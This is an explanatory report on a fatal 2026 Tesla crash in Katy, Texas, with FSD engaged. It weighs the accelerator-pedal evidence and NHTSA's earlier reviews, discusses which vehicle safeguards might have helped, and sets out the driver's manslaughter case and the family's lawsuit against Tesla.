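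Engineers have used this behaviour to look for pedal errors in recorded data. *Identifying Pedal Misapplication Behavior Using Event Data Recorders* (2022) reasons that drivers brake hard in an emergency, so a driver who hits the wrong pedal should press the accelerator harder than anyone does in normal driving. Butler's accelerator reading of 100% fits that pattern. But the method assumes that the driver was reacting to an emergency, and it is not clear what the emergency in Katy would have been before the car started to speed.

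### NHTSA's reviews of sudden acceleration in Teslas

NHTSA has twice considered whether Teslas accelerate by themselves. In 2019 Brian Sparks, an investor, petitioned the agency to recall every Model S, Model X and Model 3 built by then. Fox Business' *NHTSA clears Tesla of unintended acceleration claims* put the number at 662,000 and reported that Sparks held a short position in Tesla, so he would profit if its shares fell. His financial interest is a reason to check his evidence carefully, but most of it was other owners' complaints.

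NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021) describes a review of 217 crashes, six of which were unrelated to sudden acceleration. Investigators examined event data recorders, Tesla's logs or video for 118 of the 217. Among the crashes that involved alleged sudden acceleration and had log data, 97% showed the accelerator at 85% or more. Drivers did not brake in 90% of these crashes, and in the other 10% they braked less than a second before impact. NHTSA found no case in which the motor produced power without the pedal being pressed, and attributed the crashes to drivers pressing the accelerator when they meant to brake.

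Like NHTSA's cases, the Katy crash involved a high pedal reading and no braking, but the press lasted longer. In 97% of NHTSA's cases, the hardest press began within two seconds of the collision, whereas Butler's pedal must have been well down for at least three seconds and probably longer. This is some evidence against a pedal error, because he had more time to notice a mistake. That evidence is weaker because 86% of NHTSA's crashes happened in places such as car parks and driveways, where there is usually something to hit within two seconds.

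How fast the pedal went down would be better evidence of whether the driver was trying to brake. In one crash that NHTSA studied closely, a Model 3 was turning into its owner's driveway at about 5 mph when the accelerator went from 0% to 88% in about a second. The driver then released it and braked, but too late. A press that sudden fits Electrek's account of the Katy affidavit but not the reports from FOX 26 Houston and ABC13 Houston, in which the pedal took up to six seconds to reach the floor. If the pedal did go down gradually, the driver is less likely to have been attempting an emergency stop.

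NHTSA's review was limited because it had no crash data for 99 of the 217 incidents, and the data it did have came largely from Tesla's own sensors and logs. In older versions of the software for the Model 3, Tesla's recorder reports also showed acceleration as deceleration and the reverse. In the driveway crash, the recorder missed the late braking that appeared in the log. NHTSA caught both problems by comparing records. Neither changed a pedal reading, but they are a good reason to compare records in the Katy case too.

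The reversed figures misled Ronald Belt, one of the main critics, whose papers the Center for Auto Safety published. He argued in 2020 that a faulty brake light switch could make the brake pedal behave like an accelerator. NHTSA replied that he had relied on the reversed figures and misunderstood how the car controls its motors. In 2018 Belt had proposed that a fault in the motor speed sensor could corrupt the pedal signal because the sensor and the pedal shared a power supply. According to circuit information from Tesla, they have separate supplies.

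Another objection is that the car's design may encourage drivers to press the wrong pedal. In 2023 Costas Lakafossis, who had investigated a crash in Greece, asked NHTSA to recall all Teslas built since 2013. A Tesla slows noticeably when the driver lifts off the accelerator, because the motor recharges the battery, so people can do most of their driving with one pedal. He argued that they may then press that pedal in an emergency. His petition also blamed "specific Autopilot features" (Federal Register, 2026). He wanted drivers to have to press the brake before the car would come to a full stop or go into reverse.

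NHTSA denied this petition in March 2026, three months before the Katy crash. NHTSA's *Defect Petition Interlock Request* (2026), which covers 2,259,157 cars, says that most makers of electric cars use similar braking and that only a handful of collisions might fit the alleged defect. In those collisions, the cars had responded properly to their drivers. The agency knew of no evidence that the proposed change would have prevented them.

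These answers address Lakafossis's remedy better than his theory. A car can respond properly to every input and still have controls that make the wrong input more likely, and a feature that most electric cars share could cause errors in all of them. NHTSA said in 2021 that it had no evidence of such a design factor in Teslas. Testing for one would require comparing pedal errors per mile in cars with and without strong one-pedal braking, and neither denial includes that comparison.

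### A fault in the pedal or the software

For a fault to explain the Katy crash, it would have to get past several safeguards. In the cars that NHTSA reviewed in 2021, two independent sensors measure the accelerator's position. They have separate power and ground connections, and one sensor's voltage rises half as fast as the other's, so a fault that affects both in the same way shows up as a mismatch. A second processor compares the signals, calculates how much power the motor should be producing, and can shut the motor off. In one crash, the driver's foot damaged the pedal assembly, and the car cut the motor's power within 0.04 seconds of detecting the fault. Butler's 2025 car is newer than those cars and may have different parts, but Tesla is unlikely to have dropped such checks.

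flyingpenguin's *Tesla Suggests Accelerator Pedal Defect Maybe Responsible for Texas Woman Death*, a post by a critic of Tesla, argues that people in a panic move their feet and that the impact would make it almost impossible to keep a pedal down. On this view, a constant 100% reading through the crash points to a bad signal. But the Tesla executive Ashok Elluswamy wrote only that the pedal was still pressed after the crash, which is compatible with a varying reading, and the NTSB has published only the maximum. An impact can also throw a driver's leg forward onto the pedal or trap it there.

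FSD can make the motor accelerate the car without moving the pedal, and the pedal reading in NHTSA's cases came only from the pedal's physical position. If FSD had accelerated the car by itself, the records should therefore show high motor power with a low pedal reading. The public evidence instead shows a high pedal reading.

A pedal fault also would not explain why the driver did not brake. In the cars NHTSA reviewed, the hydraulic brakes work independently of the motor controls, and pressing the brake while the accelerator is already down cuts motor power to zero. A conscious driver with a stuck accelerator could have stopped the car by braking. A pedal fault has the least support of the four explanations, but investigators should still test the pedal assembly and look for fault codes.

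### Loss of consciousness

Butler told investigators that he had passed out. According to ABC13 Houston, he had no history of seizures, and tests for a seizure, stroke or heart attack were negative. Those results make these causes less likely, but they do not rule out an ordinary faint, which later tests often cannot detect. His lack of memory does not show that he was unconscious, since a blow to the head in the crash could also have caused it.

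The main difficulty is the timing, because Butler would have had to be awake to press the accelerator at the stop sign and then pass out within seconds, at about the moment the car began to turn left. People who faint usually go limp. A limp leg might hold the pedal partly down, but pushing it to the floor and keeping it there generally takes some force. A seizure could stiffen the leg enough to do this, but people are often confused for a while after a major seizure. Deputies described Butler as alert and coherent in hospital, though he might have recovered by then.

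### Whether supervising FSD made an error more likely

Electrek's *Tesla admits FSD was on in fatal Texas crash* (2026) argued that a pedal error in Katy would not clear Tesla, because FSD might have helped cause it. In its scenario, the car does something unexpected near the turn and the driver rushes to intervene. His feet are not over the pedals because the software has been driving, so he hits the accelerator instead of the brake, panics and holds it down.

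Good evidence supports the general concern about attention. In simulators and on test tracks, people who supervise automated driving tend to look away from the road more than people who drive for themselves, and to respond more slowly when they suddenly have to take over. NHTSA found a similar pattern in the Autopilot crashes it studied, where most drivers braked late or not at all. But researchers have mostly measured how quickly drivers brake or steer, and less often whether they press the right pedal.

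Electrek's scenario fits the details of the Katy crash less well. Electrek published the article nine days before the affidavit became public. According to the affidavit, FSD behaved normally, slowing for a stop sign and signalling for a left turn. ABC13 Houston also reported that Butler had used the software on several deliveries before the crash without trouble. He had just pressed the accelerator at the stop sign, so his foot was probably already near the pedals.

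FSD could have led to a pedal error in a more plausible way. Butler had repeatedly used the accelerator to hurry the car and had not touched the brake for at least a minute, because the software was doing the braking. If the car then reached the turn faster than he expected, he may have meant to brake but pressed the accelerator because his foot was already over it. This is also speculation, but it doesn't require a mistake by the software.

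### What further evidence could settle

The NTSB found that the driver in the 2021 crash near Spring, Texas, had pressed the accelerator to as much as 98.8% on a residential street, according to the newsletter EVWire. The agency attributed that crash to the driver's impairment by alcohol and sedating medicine, not to a pedal error. The table lists what investigators in Katy might expect to find under each explanation.

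| Explanation | Likely pedal record | Likely cabin footage | Other useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate acceleration | Gradual or repeated presses, adjusted to the road | Driver awake and looking at the road or a screen | Phone and touchscreen activity |
| Pedal misapplication | A sudden press to the floor, then held | Driver awake and alarmed | Steering force; what FSD did just before |
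| Loss of consciousness | Pressure unrelated to the road | Driver slumped or convulsing | Medical history; longer heart monitoring |
| Fault in the pedal | Two sensors that disagree, or a jump no foot could make | Driver surprised; feet probably out of view | Fault codes; tests of the pedal assembly |
| Fault in the software | High motor power with little pedal pressure | Driver surprised | FSD's commands to the motor |

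### Driver monitoring

If FSD's cabin camera detects that the driver is repeatedly looking away or holding a phone, the touchscreen shows a warning, followed by escalating warnings. Tesla says that if the driver ignores them all and does not take the wheel, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its hazard lights and pulls over.

This could protect people from an unconscious driver, but probably not from one whose foot is on the accelerator. Tesla does not say in its manual whether a pressed pedal stops the car from pulling over. The version of this sequence that NHTSA accepted in 2017 also took about 30 seconds after the first alert to begin slowing the car, and even a much faster one might not have finished in the few seconds between the missed turn and the house. If Butler had fainted with his foot off the pedals, FSD would probably have made the turn, and the car could have pulled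 over later.

Driver monitoring would help even less if one of the other explanations is correct. The camera checks where the driver is looking, so it would not catch someone who is watching the road while flooring the accelerator by mistake. Its records could still help investigators, since a warning just before the crash would suggest that the driver was distracted or unconscious.

### Automatic emergency braking

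Tesla's automatic emergency braking operates between about 5 and 200 km/h (3 to 124 mph), according to the *Collision Avoidance Assist* chapter of the Model 3 manual. The Katy car was within that range at 73 mph. But the car stops braking if the driver accelerates hard while the system is applying the brakes. An older edition of the *Model 3 Owner's Manual* defines accelerating hard as pushing the pedal from below 90% to above 90%.

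That wording leaves unclear what happens when the accelerator is already fully pressed before the system would start to brake. The parties in the *Benavides* case disputed a similar point. Tesla's warning that a car on Autosteer will not brake for obstacles while the accelerator is pressed concerns ordinary driver assistance and may not apply to emergency braking.

Emergency braking probably did not activate in Katy, because it would have switched FSD off, and the NTSB described FSD as engaged at the time of the crash. The braking system may also have had trouble recognising the house as a danger, since the manual's examples of what it detects are vehicles, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians.

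Even late braking would have made the impact less severe. If the car had cut its power and braked at 0.8 *g* for the last second, it would have hit the house at about 55 mph with 42% less energy. With two seconds of braking, it would have hit at about 38 mph with 73% less energy. These figures are optimistic because the car crossed a lawn, and tyres grip grass less well than asphalt.

Another function, Multi-Collision Braking, can apply the brakes at any speed after a first impact, but only if an airbag or seat belt tensioner has fired. Unless hitting the kerb set one off, the braking would have come too late for Avila, who was in the front room.

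### Limits on acceleration towards obstacles

Tesla has a function for pedal errors called Obstacle-Aware Acceleration. If the driver presses hard on the accelerator with an object directly ahead, the car reduces the motor's power and may brake. In Tesla's example, a car parked in front of a closed garage door still hits the door, but more gently. A hard press doesn't cancel the function, because the function is designed to respond to hard presses.

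The function works only when the car is stopped or moving at less than 16 km/h (10 mph). Butler's car may have been that slow at the stop sign, but the road ahead was apparently clear there. By the time the house was directly in its path, the car was going far too fast for the function to act.

Earlier software of this kind often failed to help even at low speed. In NHTSA's 2021 review, the software had activated in only about 13% of the sudden-acceleration crashes with log data. Tesla had designed it for cars moving straight towards an obstacle, but in most of the crashes the driver had turned the steering wheel by half a turn or more. The Katy car was going roughly straight, so its speed was the main barrier to intervention.

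### Speed limiting

FSD's speed profiles do not limit the car's speed when the driver presses the accelerator. Tesla's optional Speed Limit Mode lets an owner set a maximum speed for the car, but nothing in the public record suggests that Butler had switched it on.

A firm speed cap would have helped more than any other safeguard discussed here. If Autopilot's residential cap of 5 mph above the limit had also applied when the driver pressed the accelerator, the car would have reached the end of the street at no more than 35 mph, with at most 23% of the kinetic energy it had at 73 mph. The car would not have needed to detect the house, predict a collision or judge what the driver meant to do.

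Regulators have been reluctant to go that far. The European Union has required speed assistance in all new cars since July 2024, but a driver can switch it off or override it by pressing the accelerator.

### Automatic Collision Evasion

In September 2026, about eleven weeks after the crash, Tesla announced Automatic Collision Evasion, a function that can ignore the accelerator at road speeds. It can switch FSD on when the car detects an imminent collision that emergency braking may not prevent. According to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.27.6* (2026), it can also engage when a driver is not paying enough attention or may have switched FSD off by accident.

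Gear Live's *Tesla's FSD Can Now Take the Wheel While You're the One Driving* (2026) relays a report that the accelerator has no effect during the manoeuvre. Pressing the brake slows the car further, but only a forceful turn of the steering wheel cancels the manoeuvre. According to the same report, the function works only on divided roads at speeds below 85 mph, so it would not have operated on Rose Hollow Lane, which has no divider.

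Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving can now take over manual driving* objected that Tesla had not said whether drivers could turn the function off or how it decides that steering is safer than braking. Electrek had also seen the same generation of FSD swerve towards a ditch for no apparent reason. An unnecessary swerve could cause a crash and is usually more dangerous than unnecessary braking. Tesla has nonetheless accepted that software may override a driver's pedal input in some circumstances.

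### Current rules

UN Regulation No. 175, on Acceleration Control for Pedal Error, came into force on 23 June 2025, and the United Nations lists 59 parties to it. According to EVKX's *Pedal Misapplication Prevention*, pedal-error systems can warn the driver, cut the motor's power, brake, and hold the car after it stops. They respond to abnormal acceleration from low speed, while emergency braking responds to an imminent collision on the road.

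The standard tests reflect this low-speed purpose. In a test method published by BSI, the British standards body, the car accelerates from a standstill in a straight line towards another car. A car could pass such a test and still do nothing when the driver fully presses the accelerator at 40 mph. Amendments adopted in 2025 widened UN Regulation No. 175.

The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations of this type, but it belongs to a separate agreement under which countries write global technical regulations. A working group on pedal error held its third session in May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR on Acceleration Control for Pedal Error*. A global regulation on pedal error would affect American cars only if the US government adopted it.

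The main American rule on automatic emergency braking is the federal standard FMVSS 127, which NHTSA finalised in 2024. Notebookcheck reported that it requires every new passenger car and light truck to have the technology, including pedestrian detection, by September 2029. Its tests use other vehicles and pedestrians as obstacles, so a car can meet the standard without being able to brake for a house.

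### Whether a car should refuse the accelerator

One argument for leaving the final decision to the driver is that the driver of a Level 2 car is responsible for what it does, and it is hard to hold people responsible for a car that overrides them. Another is that software makes mistakes. If a car wrongly applied a frontage road's lower speed limit while joining a Texas motorway, and prevented the driver from accelerating, it could leave them moving slowly in front of a lorry.

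Tesla gave NHTSA a similar reason for limiting its emergency braking, saying it had designed the system to minimise the risk of preventing a driver's own evasive manoeuvre. The company said the system switched off when the driver seemed to be trying to avoid a crash by steering or braking, but did not mention accelerating in that passage. Drivers sometimes escape a collision by speeding up, but a driver who floors the accelerator towards a fixed obstacle is rarely trying to avoid it.

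The case for letting the car override a full press of the accelerator is that the driver sometimes wants to brake. In NHTSA's 2021 review, nearly all of the drivers had pressed the accelerator hard when they meant to brake. But the review covered only drivers who had complained of sudden acceleration, not people who floor the pedal on purpose, so it cannot show how often a full press is a mistake. Whether the car can intervene also matters to people outside it, such as Avila, who had not agreed to any of the risks that a driver accepts.

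The risk of overriding the driver depends on how the car does it. Steering away is the riskiest response if the software is wrong, and hard braking can cause a rear-end crash. Withholding extra power is milder. A car that stopped accelerating at 45 mph in a 30 mph zone would have 38% of the kinetic energy it has at 73 mph, even without braking. A carmaker could restrict such a rule to residential streets where the map and the cameras show the same speed limit, which would avoid most problems on motorway ramps. Drivers would occasionally lose power they had good reason to want, but few emergencies on a 30 mph street require more than 45 mph.

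## The manslaughter charge against the driver

Harris County deputies arrested Michael Butler on 1 July 2026, twelve days after the crash, and prosecutors charged him with one count of manslaughter in the 208th District Court. Much of the evidence comes from the car's records, which show that the accelerator was fully pressed and the brakes were not applied. But manslaughter in Texas also depends on what the driver was aware of, and the records are much weaker evidence of that.

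### Bail and hearings

Prosecutors asked for bail of $200,000 on the day they charged Butler. In their motion, quoted in Covering Katy News' *Prosecutors say Tesla driver accused in fatal Katy area crash*, they alleged that he had driven at 73 mph "past a group of young children" and through the front of the house while "completely sober, awake, and alert". The next day he appeared before a judge, who set bail at $150,000.

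If Butler posts bail, he must wear an ankle monitor, Reuters reported, citing the Houston station KHOU. According to Covering Katy News' *NTSB confirms Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving*, he also may not drink alcohol, possess firearms or illegal drugs, or drive without the court's permission. He must accept supervision by the county's pretrial services and stay in Harris County or a neighboring county unless the court lets him travel.

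ABC News reported that jail records listed an arraignment for 6 July, the hearing at which a defendant answers the charge. On 17 July Butler was still in jail, and his next hearing was due on 10 August. By early December 2026 there appeared to be no public report of the August hearing, an indictment, a plea or a trial, and it was unclear whether he was still in custody.

In Texas, a grand jury must normally indict a defendant before a felony case can go to trial, unless the defendant waives indictment. Grand juries sometimes refuse to indict. One in Houston rejected all charges against Jennifer Lowery, a former US attorney accused of failing to stop and give aid after a crash, according to ABA Journal's *Grand jury vetoes felony hit-and-run charges against former US attorney in Texas*.

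### Manslaughter and recklessness in Texas law

Under the Texas Penal Code, a person commits manslaughter by recklessly causing someone's death. A conviction carries two to twenty years in prison and a possible fine of up to $10,000, according to KSAT's report on another driver's case, *Man indicted for manslaughter for crash that killed mother of 5* (2021).

Under the code, a person is reckless if they are aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and consciously disregard it. Disregarding the risk must also be a "gross deviation" from the care an ordinary person would take in the same circumstances, viewed from the defendant's standpoint. Very dangerous driving is therefore not reckless by itself. For example, a driver who speeds through a stop sign has consciously disregarded a risk only if they saw the sign.

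A driver who should have been aware of such a risk but was not may be guilty of criminally negligent homicide, if that failure was a gross deviation from ordinary care. The offence normally carries a prison term of 180 days to two years. Butler's maximum sentence could therefore fall from twenty years to two, depending on what he was aware of.

Drivers in two fatal Houston crashes from August 2026 face different charges. One is charged with criminally negligent homicide over a death at a junction with a stop sign, according to the Houston Police Department's *Suspect Arrested, Charged in Fatal Crash at 7300 Moline Street* (2026). The other, who was allegedly travelling at high speed, is charged with manslaughter, according to the department's *Suspect Arrested, Charged in Fatal Crash at 5500 East Orem Drive* (2026). These cases suggest that Butler might well have faced a manslaughter charge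 in a car with no automation, though two cases do not establish a policy.

Texas law requires a charge of recklessness to specify the reckless acts. In the San Antonio case that KSAT reported, the indictment alleged that the driver had gone at an unreasonable speed and failed to brake or take evasive action. In the Katy affidavit, investigators similarly allege that Butler accelerated to an excessive speed, failed to brake, left the roadway and crashed through the front of the house, KPRC reported. The alleged acceleration matters most, because the other three acts could have followed from it, or from a blackout, without any further decision by the driver.

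### The affidavit's evidence about the driver

An arrest affidavit is an investigator's sworn account of the evidence. It has to show probable cause, a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a conviction. The defence has no chance to challenge it beforehand.

Butler had used FSD without trouble for several deliveries before the crash. This suggests that the software was working and that he knew how to use it. It is weak evidence about the last few seconds, since a system can work well for hours and then fail, and an uneventful drive can make a driver less watchful.

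The driver recalled changing the music and looking at the navigation screen. If he did either on Rose Hollow Lane, he may not have noticed that the street was about to end, but he does not remember enough to establish when he touched the screen. The car's logs might include the time. Distraction would not explain a fully pressed accelerator. It could support the charge, because choosing to look away can be reckless, but could also weaken the case, because a driver looking at a screen is less likely to be aware of a house ahead.

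Butler's statement that he "passed out" would help him if a jury believed it, so it should be treated with caution, though it may still be true. To counter it, investigators cited video of his last delivery, in which he appeared alert and walked normally, but the video does not show his condition at the moment of the crash. He also pressed the accelerator at the stop sign, shortly before the missed turn, which is better evidence that he was awake.

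The driver had no history of seizures, and his medical tests were negative. He also denied having had dizziness, blurred vision, headaches or any medical emergency before the crash. If a jury still believed that he had blacked out, these facts would help him because they suggest that he had no warning.

The tests also found no alcohol or common street drugs. Prosecutors therefore have no evidence for intoxication manslaughter, a separate offence in Texas, and cannot use drinking to show that Butler disregarded a risk. Such tests may not detect every prescribed sedative, and the NTSB blamed sedating medicine as well as alcohol for the 2021 crash near Spring. Nobody has publicly alleged that Butler had taken a sedative.

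The driver's phone contained searches such as "Tesla FSD too timid" and "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough 2026", ABC13 Houston reported. Electrek quoted another, "FSD is not aggressive enough for city driving". FOX 26 Houston dated the searches to May, so he made them at least 19 days before the crash.

The searches support the claim that he pressed the accelerator on purpose at the stop sign. They also make it hard to argue that he expected the software to drive fast in a neighbourhood. They are much weaker evidence that he wanted to drive at 73 mph, because a driver who finds FSD timid may only want it to pull away from junctions more quickly. Electrek wrote that his complaint was partly justified and that many FSD users press the accelerator at stop signs for this reason.

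### A deliberate burst of speed

If Butler kept the accelerator down on purpose, the prosecution has a strong case. An adult who drives at more than twice the limit on a residential street in daylight almost certainly knows that doing so could kill someone, and impatience does not justify the risk. Prosecutors would not have to show that he foresaw hitting a house or meant to hurt anyone.

The driver might reply that he did not recognise the danger because he expected FSD to keep steering and make the turn. The law considers the risk from the defendant's standpoint, but Tesla tells drivers to supervise the system throughout, and no software could have steered the car round the corner at that speed. He could more plausibly argue that he meant to press the pedal only briefly and misjudged how quickly the car would accelerate, though this argument gets weaker the longer the pedal was down.

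### A mistaken pedal

A driver who presses the accelerator thinking it is the brake is trying to reduce a risk, not disregarding one, so the mistake would not be reckless. A momentary slip would probably not be a gross enough failure for criminally negligent homicide either.

Prosecutors could then argue that Butler had been reckless earlier, when he kept overriding FSD in a neighbourhood, and that this led to the mistake. But they would have to prove that he knew this habit carried a substantial risk of death, which is much harder to show for rolling through a stop sign than for driving at 73 mph.

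### An unforeseen blackout

Texas punishes only voluntary conduct. If Butler was unconscious when his foot pressed the pedal, and had no reason to expect to lose consciousness, he would not be guilty of manslaughter or the lesser offence.

Warning signs would change this, because a person with uncontrolled epilepsy may be reckless in deciding to drive, even though the later seizure is involuntary. Nothing made public so far suggests that Butler had a similar reason not to drive.

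### What each side has argued so far

The table separates arguments that have appeared in court papers from those that the lawyers could still make.

| Argument | Side | In court papers by mid-July 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Butler overrode FSD on purpose because he found it too slow | Prosecution | Yes; the affidavit describes the override and the searches |
| He was sober and conscious | Prosecution | Yes, in the bail motion |
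| He knew that FSD required his attention | Prosecution | In part; the affidavit notes the requirement |
| He passed out | Defence | Only as his own statement to investigators |
| He meant to brake | Defence | Not reported; Electrek has suggested it |
| FSD confused him, or he trusted it to make the turn | Defence | Not reported |

There appears to be no public account of the defence's case. Butler's lawyer, Andrew Herreth, declined to comment when Covering Katy News asked him about part of the bail motion. Defence lawyers often say little this early, so his silence is not evidence for or against Butler.

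The defence only has to leave the jury with a reasonable doubt about recklessness, so it does not have to prove any of these explanations. But arguing for both a blackout and a pedal error would be awkward, because an unconscious driver cannot confuse the pedals. If Herreth argues that Butler pressed the wrong pedal, prosecutors can point out that Butler told investigators he had passed out. Herreth could answer that Butler does not remember the crash and was guessing.

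The defence could also challenge Butler's written consent to the searches of his car and phone, for example if he signed while still affected by his injuries. Press accounts do not describe the circumstances in which he signed.

### The Gardena conviction

The best-known earlier case also involved a Tesla going more than 70 mph on a local street. On 29 December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad, a limousine service driver, was at the wheel of a Model S on Autopilot when it left a freeway and ran a red light in Gardena, California. It hit a Honda Civic at 74 mph and killed Gilberto Alcazar Lopez, 40, and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez, 39, according to Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation*. A Tesla engineer testified that nobody had applied the brakes.

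Los Angeles County prosecutors charged Aziz Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter in October 2021, nearly two years after his crash. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported in *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash involving Autopilot* that he appeared to be the first person in the United States charged with a felony over a fatal crash that happened while partial automation was in use. The Katy charge came twelve days after the crash, perhaps partly because Butler let investigators download the car's data.

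Aziz Riad first pleaded not guilty, but in June 2023 he pleaded no contest to both counts of manslaughter with gross negligence. He had faced more than seven years in prison, according to Fortune's *Tesla driver to pay 23k in restitution* (2023). The judge instead gave him probation, including 90 days of house arrest, 31 days of work service and 100 hours of community service, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*. Associated Press' *As Criminal Case Against Tesla Driver Wraps Up, Questions About Autopilot Endure* (2023) reported that Lorena Ochoa, whose spouse died in the crash, thought both Aziz Riad and Tesla should face harsher consequences.

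A defendant who pleads no contest accepts a conviction without admitting guilt. The plea ended the case before a jury could decide whether trusting Autopilot excused him.

### The Uber and Key Largo cases

In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Its safety driver, an employee whose job was to watch the road and intervene, was charged with negligent homicide and eventually pleaded guilty to a different felony. JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023) notes that automation was controlling the steering, speed and braking in both this crash and the one in Gardena. In the Katy case, prosecutors accuse Butler of overriding the software rather than trusting it too much, so reliance on the system is a less natural defence for him.

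The 2019 Key Largo crash is closer to the Katy case, because George McGee was also pressing the accelerator while the software steered. He was fined $1,000 and settled a civil claim, according to a Marquette University Law School post. The post calls this little more than "a slap on the wrist" and welcomes the charge in Katy. It counts the Katy case as only the second criminal prosecution of its kind, to the writer's knowledge, but leaves out the Uber case.

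None of these cases produced a ruling on whether relying on driver assistance is a defence or can itself be reckless. The two convictions show only that a driver can be guilty of a crime while automation is controlling the car. They are also hard to compare with ordinary practice. The Daily Journal considered the Gardena charge itself notable because negligent drivers in similar crashes without automation often face no criminal charge.

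Mark Geistfeld, the law professor interviewed in NYU Law's *In a Q&A, Mark Geistfeld examines the first criminal prosecution*, discussed the Gardena case in Route Fifty's *Who's Responsible if a Tesla on Autopilot Kills Someone?* (2022). He said it could become a "profound shift" in the law if it meant that people could more easily become criminally liable "simply by relying on the technology". Convicting Butler of deliberately speeding would not settle whether drivers can be criminally liable for relying on the software, because his offence would be taking control of the speed himself.

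## The family's lawsuit against Tesla

On 23 June 2026, four days after the crash, Martha Avila's daughter and son-in-law, Jennifer and Justin Barbour, sued Tesla and Michael Butler in the 61st District Court of Harris County. Most reports give that date, though Electrek's *Tesla sued over fatal crash in Texas home that killed 76-year-old woman* gives 22 June and Engadget gives 24 June. Tesla could owe the family money even if a jury convicts Butler of manslaughter, because a civil jury in Texas can divide the fault for a death between a driver and a carmaker.

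### The family's claims

The suit combines wrongful death and survival claims, according to Covering Katy News. In Texas, a wrongful death claim compensates the spouse, children and parents of the person who died for their own loss, so Jennifer Barbour can bring one. Her husband, Justin, cannot, but he can claim for his own injuries. A survival claim belongs to the estate and covers what Avila could have claimed herself, such as damages for her pain before she died. The family's lawyer, Ryan Zehl, said in ABC News' *Family sues Tesla after woman killed by vehicle allegedly in self-driving mode* (2026) that the crash left the house uninhabitable and that the family had been living in a hotel.

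The family's main claims against Tesla are design defect and failure to warn. They allege that Autopilot and FSD did not adequately detect hazards or monitor the driver, and that Tesla did not adequately warn drivers about the systems' limitations. They say the car either failed to recognise the end of the street or experienced "Sudden Unintended Acceleration", a problem they allege Tesla knew about and did not fix. They also accuse Tesla of deceptive marketing, and both Tesla and Butler of negligence, according to TTNews' *Tesla Sued After Woman Was Killed by Car Crashing Into House* (2026). Electrek also reports a claim of gross negligence against Butler, which in Texas means knowing of an extreme risk and going ahead with conscious indifference to others' safety.

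The Barbours are seeking more than $1 million, plus punitive damages. Texas plaintiffs have to choose from a few set ranges, and "over $1 million" is the highest, so the figure is not much of a guide to what the family thinks the case is worth.

To show that Tesla knew of the danger, the petition cites earlier recalls, federal investigations and a 2023 Washington Post analysis that linked Autopilot to at least 17 fatal incidents. Much of this history concerns Autopilot and inattentive drivers, so Tesla will probably object that those crashes were too different from a crash in which the driver floored the accelerator with FSD on.

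### The suit from June to December

The family had amended its petition by 25 June, nearly three weeks before the NTSB's notice. At the time, its lawyers doubted Tesla's account of the pedal. In ABC7 Chicago's *Family of woman killed when Tesla crashed into Texas home suing company* (2026), Chris Adkins, one of the lawyers, called the account "a little bit fishy" and reasoned that a driver who kept his foot down until the car stopped "should have a shattered leg".

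Adkins's objection applies only to the moments after the impact. The NTSB has since confirmed that the pedal reached 100% before the crash, and police found no mechanical fault, so the claim that the car accelerated by itself now has little support. Lawyers often plead alternative theories early in a case and drop some later.

Tesla had not answered the suit by 25 June. Defendants in Texas have about three weeks to answer after being served, so Tesla's answer was probably due in July or August. Texas defendants usually begin with a general denial. By early December 2026, there appeared to be no public report of Tesla's answer, a change to the pleadings after the NTSB notice, or a trial date.

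The case will probably stay in state court. A company can often move a suit to federal court if the plaintiffs are from another state, but Tesla has its headquarters in Texas, where the Barbours live.

The family's case will depend heavily on the evidence it can get from Tesla before trial. In its petition, the family demands that Tesla preserve the car, its event data recorder, the Autopilot and FSD logs, software versions, and camera and sensor data. A court can order Tesla to hand over records that the family could not otherwise see. Butler may be less helpful, since he can refuse to testify while he faces a criminal charge.

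### What the family must prove in Texas

Under the Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code, a family that alleges a design defect must prove that a safer alternative design existed and that the defect was a "producing cause" of the death. Texas courts also require the family to prove that the design made the product unreasonably dangerous, which involves weighing the product's usefulness against its risks.

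An alternative design counts as safer if it would probably have prevented the death, or significantly reduced the risk of it, without substantially reducing the product's usefulness. It must also have been technologically and economically feasible when the product left the manufacturer's control. The family does not have to show that another carmaker was already selling such a design, because the code also covers designs that were "reasonably achievable" with the knowledge of the time.

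A producing cause is a substantial factor in bringing about the death, without which the death would not have happened, and a death can have several. This requirement is a serious difficulty for the family because most of the defects described in the petition might have made no difference to whether the death occurred.

FSD was not controlling the car's speed, so the crash would probably have happened even if the software had recognised the end of Rose Hollow Lane. Better driver monitoring probably would not have prevented it either while the accelerator was down.

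To prove failure to warn, the family would have to show that a better warning would have changed what Butler did. Tesla's European manual includes a warning that pressing the accelerator may compromise FSD's ability to react, which the American edition of April 2025 lacks. This difference could help the family, but the European edition dates from July 2026, after the crash. The danger of driving 73 mph on a residential street is also obvious without a warning.

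A limit on speed while the driver presses the accelerator would meet the causation test much more easily, because it would have made the impact far less severe. Tesla already had similar functions in Autopilot's residential speed cap and Speed Limit Mode. It could reply that a firm cap would make the car less useful, or less safe in an emergency.

Press accounts of the petition do not mention a speed cap. The lack of one would be a defect in how the car responds to the accelerator, whether or not FSD is on, but the petition concerns the driver assistance systems. The family may have to amend it again to argue that Tesla should have provided a cap, which looks like its best argument.

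Tesla's later software could also come up at trial. Texas courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later improvement to prove a defect, but they can allow it as proof that a design was feasible if the manufacturer disputes that. Automatic Collision Evasion, announced in September 2026, shows that a Tesla can override the accelerator pedal at road speeds, but it is weaker evidence of what Tesla could have built in 2025.

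Under Texas law, courts also presume that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met a mandatory federal safety standard for the risk that caused the harm. No federal standard governs how well a Level 2 system must drive or monitor the driver, so Tesla would struggle to use this presumption for FSD.

### How percentages of fault determine what each defendant pays

If the jury finds both defendants at fault, it assigns each a percentage of the responsibility. A defendant normally pays only its own share of the compensatory damages, but one that is more than 50% responsible is liable for all of them. The family cannot collect more than the total, and a defendant that pays more than its share can seek the excess from the other.

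Suppose the jury sets compensatory damages at $10 million.

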